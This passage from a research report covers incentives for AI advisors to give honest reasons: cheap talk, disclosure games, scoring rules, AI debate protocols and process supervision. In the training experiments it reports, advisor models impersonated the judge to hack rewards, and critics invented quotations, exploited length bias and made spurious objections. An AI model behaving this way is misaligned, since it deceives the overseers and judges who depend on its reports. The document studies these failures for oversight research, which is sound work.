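An advisor's rankings can be more credible than its praise. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants only to make a sale. The buyer will buy at most one, and the values to the buyer of each good and of buying nothing are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer has no reason to believe claims that a good is excellent, because the seller would make them whether or not they were true. But the buyer can believe the seller about which good is better, since the seller gains equally from either sale. This comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The result requires the seller to be indifferent between the goods, so it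 would not hold for an AI advisor that favors one option.

### Evidence the judge can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom introduced in separate 1981 papers, in which an advisor can withhold information but cannot lie. Ruling out lies can be enough to make the judge fully informed.

Suppose an auditor has given a firm a certificate with a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The broker can show the lender the certificate or keep quiet, and wants the lender to think as well of the firm as possible. If the lender took silence to mean an average firm, worth 50, every broker with a score above 50 would show it. The lender would then take silence to mean a score below 50, averaging 25, so brokers with scores between 25 and 50 would show theirs too. The argument repeats until only a score of 0 stays hidden,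 a process economists call unravelling.

This depends on the lender knowing that a certificate exists. Suppose brokers have one only 80% of the time. A broker with a poor score can then stay silent, and the lender can't tell whether that broker has a certificate. Brokers will withhold any score below the lender's estimate of the score when a broker shows nothing, which works out at about 31. If only half of brokers have certificates, they will withhold scores up to 41.

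Costs have a similar effect. If showing the certificate costs the broker the equivalent of ten points of the lender's opinion, brokers with scores below 20 hide them. Hidden scores then average 10, so the lender assumes 10 when a broker shows nothing. A broker with a score of 20 does equally well either way, because showing it yields 20 minus the cost of 10. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews how this works in markets, including whether sellers test too little or too much when tests cost money.

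Unravelling also requires a suspicious judge, and people often are not suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple version of the game in the laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, and their predictions of how receivers would react were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting about what they had not seen, unless they got repeated feedback. People who ask an AI a single question about a medical or legal problem rarely get such feedback.

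Most real advice draws on many documents instead of one certificate, so an advisor has more choice about which ones to show. If an advisor holds three documents, each as likely to favour the firm as not, all three will be favourable one time in eight. If it holds ten, it can find at least three favourable ones about 95% of the time. Three favourable documents are therefore strong evidence if the advisor holds only three and almost no evidence if it holds ten, and the lender can't tell how many it holds.

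This problem is easier to solve with an AI advisor than with a human expert. Software can record every document the AI opens, so the judge knows what it could have shown. Software can also check that each quotation appears in its source, which matters because a language model can invent a citation and so break the rule against lying. But a log of what the advisor read doesn't show how it weighed the documents. The judge can't check that part of a rationale, so the results on cheap talk apply to it.

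### Advocates with opposite interests

Competing advisors can make up for a judge who trusts too easily. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), considered judges who take evidence at face value and do not know what to ask for. Suppose a second advisor also holds the firm's certificate and wants the lender to think as badly of the firm as possible. Whenever the lender's estimate is wrong, one of the two advisors gains by showing the certificate. The lender therefore reaches the right belief without needing to be suspicious when an advisor stays silent.

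This works only if both advisors have the evidence and, for each possible error, at least one of them gains from correcting it. Two copies of the same trained model probably share their leanings, so asking both for advice would not give them opposing incentives. A developer would have to reward them for opposite verdicts, as in debate between AI systems, which the next section covers.

When a judge can't verify advisors' claims, it can sometimes get truthful reports by penalizing disagreement. Wolitzky describes a scheme in which two advisors both know the facts, and the judge responds to any mismatch between their reports with an action that both dislike. Each advisor then does best to tell the truth if it expects the other to. The scheme is fragile in practice, because honest advisors who saw slightly different evidence would also disagree, and two copies of a model with the same slant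 could agree on a false answer.

Opposed advisors may search harder for evidence as well as disclose more. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole studied a judge who can reward advisors only according to the judge's decision. There may be evidence for a change in either direction, and the judge keeps things as they are if a search finds evidence for neither or both.

Suppose each search costs $100 of effort and has a 30% chance of finding something. Each direction has one advisor as its advocate, who earns a bonus if the decision goes that way. An advocate wins when it finds evidence and its opponent does not, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A bonus of about $476 ($100 / 0.21) therefore covers the cost of searching, and the two advocates together cost $200 on average.

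A single advisor could instead be asked to search in both directions, with a bonus for any change. It would win the bonus 30% of the time with one search and only 42% of the time with two, because finding both kinds of evidence cancels out. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to rise to about $833 and the expected cost to $350. The advisor also has a reason to hide evidence, since if it found both kinds, it could win the bonus by showing only one.

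The saving of $150 is irrelevant to a developer training a model, because the developer does not pay the model in dollars. The weak incentive for the second search still matters. If each search succeeds 60% of the time, an advisor that searches once wins the bonus 60% of the time, and one that searches twice wins it only 48% of the time, so no bonus, however large, makes a lone advisor look at both sides. The argument applies to any model whose reward depends on changing a decision. It does not apply where the developer can observe outcomes and use a proper scoring rule, because the model then earns as much for evidence against a change as for evidence in favor of it.

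In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein asked how a judge with little time should run a debate. In their model, each of five aspects of a question is equally likely to favour either side, and the side with at least three should win. The speakers know all five aspects and can prove any that favours them, but the judge has time to hear only two.

If only one side speaks and the judge accepts any two favourable aspects, a side with exactly two of the five will always win when it should lose. A better rule accepts two aspects only if both come from the first three or both come from the last two. Any side with at least three favourable aspects has such a pair. Of the ten ways to have exactly two, only four satisfy the rule, so the judge errs in four of the 32 possible cases.

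Letting the other side reply cuts this to three. The first speaker names one aspect, and the judge accepts only certain aspects as a reply to it. For instance, aspect 2 may answer aspect 1 while aspect 4 may not, although both matter equally to the right verdict. This helps the judge because the first speaker tries to open with an aspect that the other side can't answer with a permitted reply, and a speaker with a weak case often can't find one. The rules work only if each side can see its best move and the judge applies the rules mechanically. Trained models might meet the first condition after enough practice, but a person reading the exchange might well be swayed by a good reply that the rules exclude.

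### Holding reasons back for later

An advisor may also gain by choosing when to give its reasons. It can't if it is rewarded by a market scoring rule and nobody else is reporting, because the scores of intermediate forecasts cancel out. For example, an advisor that moves the judge from 50% to 80% earns the same total score in two steps as in one.

An advisor's incentives change when other advisors also report. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a clue that is right 80% of the time, and the clues are independent given the outcome. If the forecast starts at 50%, whoever reports first expects to earn 0.19 and the other expects only 0.13, because the forecast already reflects part of what the second clue shows. Alice should therefore report at once rather than let Bob go first.

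Now suppose each of them sees one coin flip and the question is whether the two coins match. One coin gives no information about this, so if they share only forecasts, each will honestly report 50% forever. To find the answer, they have to combine their underlying reasons, which here are the flips they saw. But if Alice reveals her flip first, the forecast stays at 50% and she earns nothing, while Bob then knows the answer and earns ln 2, or 0.69. Each would therefore rather wait for the other.

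In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) prove that traders in a prediction market rush to reveal strong substitutes and delay revealing strong complements for as long as possible. Pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once you have the other, like a barometer reading and a cloudy sky when you are deciding whether to take an umbrella. They are complements if each is worth more once you have the other, like the temperature and the dew point, because the gap between them helps predict rain. "Strong" means that this also holds for partial or blurred versions of each piece, which a trader could reveal instead. A designer cannot always prevent the delay by changing the scoring rule, because some information does not act as substitutes under any rule.

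An advisor can lose by speaking early even when its evidence is useful on its own. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount. Two different clues therefore reveal the exact answer, which is halfway between them. An expert gets a clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If the expert speaks on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of working out the answer on Monday, and the expert has only a 25% chance of announcing it first on Tuesday. If the expert keeps quiet on Sunday, its chance of announcing the answer first rises to 75%. Under the log score, the reward for announcing the exact answer first is large enough that the expert does better by keeping quiet.

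Ban's preferred remedy is to discount each forecast's score according to when it was made, so that waiting reduces the forecaster's pay. Under mild conditions, this restores prompt honesty unless one person's clue, combined with the outcome, determines the other's. The coin example is one of these exceptions, and no discount gives the first speaker anything to lose by waiting. Another remedy is to pay everyone the score of the final forecast. This gives everyone a reason to be honest, but it also pays people who contribute nothing and does not reward speed.

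A model trained to maximise its total reward over a long project may gain by delaying its reasons, whereas a model that answers a question only once has no later chance to give them. This can happen even if the model is the only advisor, because the judge may learn things between its reports. For example, if a patient expects a test result that will make the advisor's reasons more informative, an advisor rewarded for improving the patient's forecast may expect a larger reward for explaining after the result arrives. But the patient may need the explanation sooner, perhaps to decide whether to take the test.

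### Advisors who care about the decision

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only for a forecaster with no other stake in the forecast. In an example from *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011), a mayor asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a ceremony in the park and one in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so may have a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

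Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 40%, and the booking is worth 0.1 log-score units to the forecaster. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% can gain that 0.1 by reporting just over 40%, while losing only about 0.02 in expected score. The forecaster gains from exaggerating in this way for any belief from about 19% up to 40%, so the mayor would see suspiciously many forecasts just above 40%.

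Boutilier's solution is to set a payment that, combined with the forecaster's own benefit, forms a proper scoring rule. Here the mayor can deduct 0.1 whenever the ceremony goes to the hall. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from either location and reports honestly. The forecaster does not need to know the mayor's 40% threshold in advance, provided it can confirm the decision later.

The mayor needs to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster. If the true value is 0.12 and the mayor deducts 0.1, a forecaster whose belief is between about 30% and 40% still has a reason to exaggerate. Boutilier proves limits on how much the forecaster will misreport and how much the mayor will lose when the benefit is uncertain. He also suggests setting the payment to penalize misreporting most heavily near the points where the mayor's decision changes, since a false report elsewhere is less likely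 to alter it.

This is hard to apply to a trained model, because nobody can directly measure how strongly it favors each decision, and its leaning may change from one topic to another. A developer could look for a leaning by keeping the evidence the same and changing the threshold that the model is told will trigger the decision. An honest forecast should stay the same, so if the forecast shifts with the threshold, the decision is probably influencing it.

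Boutilier's model also assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision. This is true of the ceremony, because people can see whether it rains wherever the ceremony is held. But a lender who refuses a loan never finds out whether the firm would have repaid it. An advisor that leans towards refusal can therefore exaggerate the risk of default without later being scored against the outcome, and the lender can only examine its reasons.

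### Answering for the process or for the result

Psychologists have tested what happens when people must answer for their reasoning. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines accountability in terms of "who must answer to whom for what". People answer for how they reached a judgment under process accountability, and for whether it was right under outcome accountability.

Many earlier experiments favoured process accountability. People who had to answer for their results were more likely to stick with failing choices, and thought in less complex ways, than people who had to answer for how they decided. But most of those experiments lasted a single session and used stable tasks, where following good practice fairly reliably gives good results.

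Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability, a hybrid of the two, or a control group. Over ten months, the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. They gave probabilities with written justifications and could update their forecasts. To measure whether the explanations helped other people, the researchers also asked readers how much they had relied on the shared information and checked whether those readers' own accuracy improved.

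Accountable forecasters did better than the control group. Those held accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those held accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But the process group wrote explanations that improved readers' accuracy more. The hybrid group forecast more accurately than the process group and shared knowledge more effectively than the outcome group. Of the evidence from people, this is the closest to the problem that opened the report, because the forecasters held accountable only for accuracy became the most accurate but were less useful to others.

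Some of the likely causes don't apply to a trained model. Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to make people self-conscious and wary of departing from standard practice, and outcome accountability to leave them free to experiment. A model doesn't get self-conscious, so it might not lose accuracy when a developer also scores its reasons. But the risk of box-ticking is probably greater, because a model in training can make many thousands of attempts to please the same evaluator, far more practice than a forecaster gets from 137 questions. Empty explanations are less likely to pass the tournament's check on readers' accuracy than a rating of explanation quality, because the check requires readers to forecast better.

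## Having advisors dispute each other's reasons before a judge

The opposed advocates in the economic models already had a stake in the decision, whereas in debate between AI systems the reward creates the opposition. Two advisors argue against each other, and a judge decides who wins. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge directly. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one advisor argues to the judge unopposed.

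The judge's verdict determines the advisors' reward, so nobody has to know the right answer. That makes debate useful where advisors can't be scored on their answers alone, but only if the verdicts are good enough to train on. A judge can also reach the right verdict without understanding much about the question, and most experiments have measured only the verdicts.

### How the game works

Each advisor sees the question and states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so neither advisor has a reason to hold back criticism of the other. In training, a single model usually plays both sides, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce statements that win.

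Suppose a lender asks whether a firm will default within the year. One advisor says yes, because a large loan falls due in June and the firm lacks the cash to repay it. A second advisor disagrees, saying the bank has agreed to extend the loan. The first answers that the extension lapses if profits fall below a set level, and that they fell below it last quarter. The lender can check that claim by looking up one profit figure, though it could not have analysed the whole firm.

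Each reply picks one point to dispute, so the judge follows a single path through a large tree of possible arguments. If every statement left room for two replies, there would be about a million possible debates of twenty moves. The judge can rely on the path taken only if both sides play well, because then a claim survives only when the opponent had no better reply anywhere else in the tree. Irving and his co-authors showed that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle a much larger class of problems by hearing a debate than by checking one advisor's evidence. But perfect play can require unlimited computing power.

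The proposal also assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every step of an argument, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can recognise. The opponent loses this advantage if the judge finds the lie more appealing than the refutation, or if the refutation is too long or subtle to follow.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) tested whether models argue better for what they believe. It identified four models' views on 145 moral and opinion questions by asking each question several times and in different wordings. The models then debated with a weaker model as judge, and they won more often when defending their own view. Yet when another model compared arguments by the same debater, it tended to give higher ratings to those that opposed the debater's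 view, particularly for clarity and relevance. The results suggest that sincerity helps a debater win, but they cannot show whether defending the correct answer also helps, because these questions have no agreed answers.

The same experiments revealed two other problems. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to favor, based on a description of the judge, even when they disagreed with it. Also, a debater who could read the other's statement before replying in the same round had a significant advantage. Many debate experiments avoid this by having both sides write at the same time.

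### Flaws that neither side can find

A false argument can also survive debate because neither debater can find its flaw. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines an obfuscated argument as a false argument whose flaw is computationally intractable for both debaters to identify.

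For example, a quick test can show that a number several hundred digits long is not prime, but finding its factors may take longer than anyone can wait. Suppose a dishonest advisor claims that such a number is prime and offers a thousand-step argument. Each step states that no factor lies in a particular range, and the ranges together cover everything up to the number's square root. If the number is the product of two different primes, exactly one step is false. The opponent knows from the quick test that the conclusion is wrong, but neither advisor can tell which step is false. If the opponent has to pick one step to challenge, it has a one in a thousand chance of picking the false one.

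Here the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead, but most real disputes have no such test. The judge can't rule against an argument just because it is too long to check, since honest arguments about difficult subjects are often long too.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate. The advisor breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the critic gives a probability for each instead of having to find the flaw. The advisor must then choose one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

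Suppose a conclusion is right only if 100 independent steps are all right, and the critic suspects a flaw but does not know where it is. The critic can give each step a 99% chance of being right, which implies only a 37% chance that the conclusion is right. The advisor cannot easily beat these estimates, because it does not know where the flaw is either.

Changing each estimate from 99% to 100% raises the conclusion's probability from 37% to 100%, and no human judge can measure such small differences. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small errors about the steps do not change the conclusion much. Irving adds that the advisor must know how to answer its own claims correctly.

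*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which an advisor again breaks its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. The critic can either dispute one of the smaller claims or make the advisor lose at once by showing that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Their example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers in a field are correct and support it. If the advisor says that two thirds of the papers do, but the true share is at most half, it has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who doesn't know where the errors are can pick a paper at random from the two thirds and have at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a misdescribed one. But if the advisor says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one error would overturn the result, and the critic might have to check all 50. Under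 the new rules, the critic can object to that argument as too sensitive.

The general version uses a number called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, which is 4 in the example with two thirds of the papers. With the right method of picking claims, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false one at each level. If the advisor supports each smaller claim with still smaller ones, down to a depth of d, the critic's chance of following an error all the way down is at least 1/ρ^d.

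With ρ = 4 and three levels, each repetition has a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, so about 290 repetitions give a 99% chance of catching it. If every claim split into 99 smaller ones, checking all the claims at the bottom would take almost a million judgments.

Li and colleagues prove that, on every question, honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average across questions, and the critic's winning strategy may depend on what the advisor does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgments only as yes-or-no answers and assumes nothing about how people arrive at them.

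Under this protection, an honest advisor cannot win with a true but finely balanced case. Li and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable because an argument that depends on many uncertain human judgments all being right deserves suspicion. But an advisor trained this way would have a reason to avoid finely balanced evidence even when it gives the most accurate account of a subject.

These results are mathematical, and experiments have barely tested them. Irving has said that experiments since the original proposal have lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. He hopes for more studies with people and for question sets designed to expose the problem.

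People also disagree about whether human institutions can align superintelligent systems. In August 2026, Irving debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected the task to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving indicated strong disagreement. The experiments below cannot settle this because none involves a superintelligent advisor.

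### What a hidden text contributed

Early tests used reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer these questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) then gave skilled human debaters a text that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate also helped when the debaters were language models, again with a hidden text.

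This success is partly due to the hidden text. A debater who has the text can quote the passage that settles the question, which helps even if the judge is no better at following arguments. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The 2026 experiments mostly study this harder case, in which the judge has all the necessary information but cannot reliably work out the answer.

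### Training a model through debate

Most of these studies ran debates between models that had already been trained, so they could not show what advisors would learn from the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate during training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model acts as the judge.

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. An advisor wrote a solution, and a critic, played by the same model, wrote an objection to it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the advisor, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but did not use them in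 this training.

At its best, the model trained by debate solved 74.7% of new problems. A model trained with the same judge but no critic solved 72.6%, and one trained directly on the correct answers solved 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between those two models.

Two percentage points is a small gain, but the models differed more after their peaks. Without a critic, the advisor learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the advisor's accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters because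 a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long responses. In early runs with no length limit, its objections grew much longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to impose word limits, and limits of up to 150 words worked. They think that without such restrictions, debate training leads to judge exploitation by default. But the limits also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to convey reasons.

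Telling the critic to be honest did not help. After training, critics prompted to confirm correct solutions and object only to important flaws behaved the same way as critics prompted to make the strongest case against every solution. Both pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over ambiguous wording, and they rarely conceded. The zero-sum reward explains this, since a critic earns nothing by agreeing with a correct solution.

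The behaviour was worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critics invented quotations and falsely accused the advisor of misreading the question. Letting the advisor reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. Debate can therefore train a better problem-solver even when much of the argument is poor.

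Wells and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results in concurrent work. Their advisors became more accurate at mathematics, but their critics learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the solution first and condemn it in its last turn, when the advisor could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of the problems before training. Still, Kenton and colleagues' own runs without word limits suggest that both teams met the same problem and that restraining the critic accounted for much of the difference in their results.

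In another test, Kenton and colleagues gave a critic the correct verdicts during training. It learned to classify solutions well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. They suggest the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. An advisor with good reasons may therefore still need different training to convey them.

### When a critic helps the judge

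*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied which judges benefit from a critic, without training any models. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In debate, a second copy of that model could agree or disagree with the answer, so it did not have to attack correct answers. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was right.

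The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy. Elasky and colleagues gave equal weight to how well judges identified right answers and how well they identified wrong ones, so a judge could not score well by accepting every answer. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
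|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a reliable gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this. Those judges also checked less after the critic objected, and tended to summarise the objection as if it were testimony. A critic can therefore make a judge think less about the question, much as an unopposed advisor can.

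Debate helped mainly by getting judges to reject more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, it cut the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many right answers as before. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it.

Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later exchanges changed only 1% to 6% of the verdicts in those pairings. A designer who wants a single verdict can therefore save money by asking for only one critique. Kenton and colleagues found an exception for a weakened judge during training, where the advisor's reply helped protect against a critic that had learned to bluff.

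With only five pairings, it is hard to say why debate succeeded in some and failed in others. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so the judge's general ability might explain the difference. A later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), extends the results to mathematics and describes the condition for success as a threshold of judge capability. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler one, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because consultancy improved.

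### People and panels as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each had one true and one false statement for the debaters to defend. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Participants picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

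Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, where people could question a single advisor that might be defending the false statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Consultancy still made people more confident.

The comparison is weaker evidence than these changes suggest. The debate group started about 10 points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It finished about 9 points higher, but each group had fewer than a hundred people, so a difference of that size could be due to chance. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% was also not far above the 50% that guessing would give. But people who were more confident after the debate were more likely to be right. Across this group and the group that went on to discuss the debates, 61% of judgments were correct, compared with 75% of the roughly one in four judgments made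 with at least 85% reported confidence.

Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be due to chance. Many of the facts were probably in these models' training data, so the debates gave them less new information than they would give most people. In other tests, the researchers instructed models to hold false beliefs, which makes it hard to tell whether a model that kept its belief was unpersuaded or just following instructions.

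A jury might make a judge's weaknesses harder to exploit, as Voudouris and colleagues (2026) have argued, provided its members have different weaknesses. When Carro and colleagues combined people's judgments into votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62% to 63%.

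The accuracy of a panel of models depended on which models were in it. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to join the majority, and those in the minority gave up their view more often when it was correct than when it was wrong. When seven judges drawn from several models discussed a debate without having to agree, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given those judges different demographic profiles, so the improvement may not come from the mixture of models alone.

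### A right verdict without an explanation

Debate rewards arguments that move the judge's verdict on the current question, with no extra reward for those that would also help the judge with the next one. The lender who checks one profit figure may learn that this firm is likely to default, but not how to assess another firm's debts. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, a person may see only whether one paper supports a claim, although the guarantee concerns a conclusion that depends on hundreds of papers. Christiano had noticed the same weakness in his advisor game, where the judge could find the honest advisor without learning why the decision was good.

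The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues separates answers from reasons even more sharply. They instructed the judge to rule only on the final answer, so a correct answer was supposed to win even if its derivation was faulty. If the critic exposed a fault in the derivation, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right. Accuracy on new problems, their main measure of success, does not show whether the solutions became easier to understand.

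A good objection may also teach little. On a programming problem, a critic can name an input for which the program gives the wrong output. The judge can confirm this and correctly reject the program without learning how to write a better one. That is enough for someone who only needs to avoid a faulty program, but a student or a programmer who has to fix it needs more than the failing input.

Carro and colleagues tested whether people could use what they had read to answer a related question. In one example, a debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The later question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A person who learned from the debate that such aircraft had carried passengers could work out the answer.

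People answered 58.4% of these related questions correctly, compared with 50.6% of the questions they had answered before the debate. The 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues argue that the benefit does transfer, because people did about as well on related questions as on the ones debated. But the uncertainty in that comparison ranges from about 13 points worse on the related questions to 15 points better, so the experiment cannot distinguish full transfer from almost none.

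Even a clear gain would have been evidence of only limited learning. The researchers required each debater to argue in line with a general belief about the topic, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed, and that belief also suggested the answer to the related question. People could have answered that question correctly by remembering that one fact, without getting any better at judging new arguments.

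## Rewarding each step of the reasoning and its checkability

In a debate, the judge rules on the final answer, so an advisor can win with faulty reasoning if its answer is right. Process supervision instead rewards each step of the reasoning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) contrasts it with outcome supervision, which gives only one total reward for the whole attempt. A prover-verifier game rewards an advisor for writing whole solutions that a much weaker model can check correctly.

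Researchers have tested both ideas mostly on mathematics problems with known answers, which makes it easy to see how rewarding reasons affects accuracy. Few experiments have tested whether the resulting reasons are easier for people to use.

### Labelling and scoring steps

In a school problem, a square garden has sides of 4 metres, fencing costs $5 a metre and a gate adds $20. An advisor correctly works out in four steps that enclosing the garden costs $100. The last two columns of the table are invented for illustration.

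| Step | Taken on its own | Continuations that reach $100 | Step scorer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The garden is square, so each side is 4 metres. | Right | 8 of 8 | 0.95 |
| 2. The fencing needed is the garden's area, 4 × 4 = 16 metres. | Wrong | 7 of 8 | 0.10 |
| 3. At $5 a metre, 16 metres cost $80. | Right | 8 of 8 | 0.90 |
| 4. Adding $20 for the gate gives $100. | Right | 8 of 8 | 0.95 |

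Step 2 is wrong because a fence follows the perimeter. Four sides of 4 metres also come to 16, so the final answer is still correct, and answer-only scoring gives this solution the full reward of 1. But someone who used the same method on a garden with 5-metre sides would buy 25 metres of fencing instead of 20.

People can label the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), annotators looked for the first step with a major mistake, meaning one that stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right solution. Every earlier step counted as right and every later one as wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one, producing about 800,000 labels.

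Because human labels are expensive, many developers estimate them by having a model continue the solution many times from the end of each step. The label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. Most continuations from step 2 reach $100, since 16 is the number they need. A stronger model can also read the solution and label its steps, which is cheap but passes on that model's mistakes. Sometimes a program can label the steps. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the number each step produced with the calculations in a reference solution. That method would also accept step 2, because 16 matches.

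A process reward model, or step scorer, learns to predict these labels. It reads the solution up to the end of a step and gives a probability that the step is right. It is trained with the log score, so its expected score is highest when it reports the true chance of each label. Its predictions therefore depend on how the steps were labelled. A scorer trained on annotators' labels might give step 2 a probability of 10%, while one trained on continuations would give it nearly 90%.

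Developers then have to combine the step scores into one reward. Lightman and colleagues multiply them to estimate the probability that every step is right, which here is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.08. Another method uses the lowest score, 0.10. Palandye and colleagues use the share of steps that are right, which here is three quarters if an annotator labels the steps.

The formula used to combine step scores affects how an advisor learns to write. Multiplying the scores favours fewer, larger steps, because ten steps at 95% give 0.60 while the same solution written as two steps at 95% gives 0.90. Rewarding the share of right steps favours padding, since adding four trivial but true steps would raise the garden solution from 3/4 to 7/8. Palandye and colleagues therefore deducted reward when a solution had more than one and a half times as many steps as the reference. Taking the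 lowest score largely avoids both problems, but then an advisor gains nothing from improving any step except the worst.

### Reasoning errors behind correct answers

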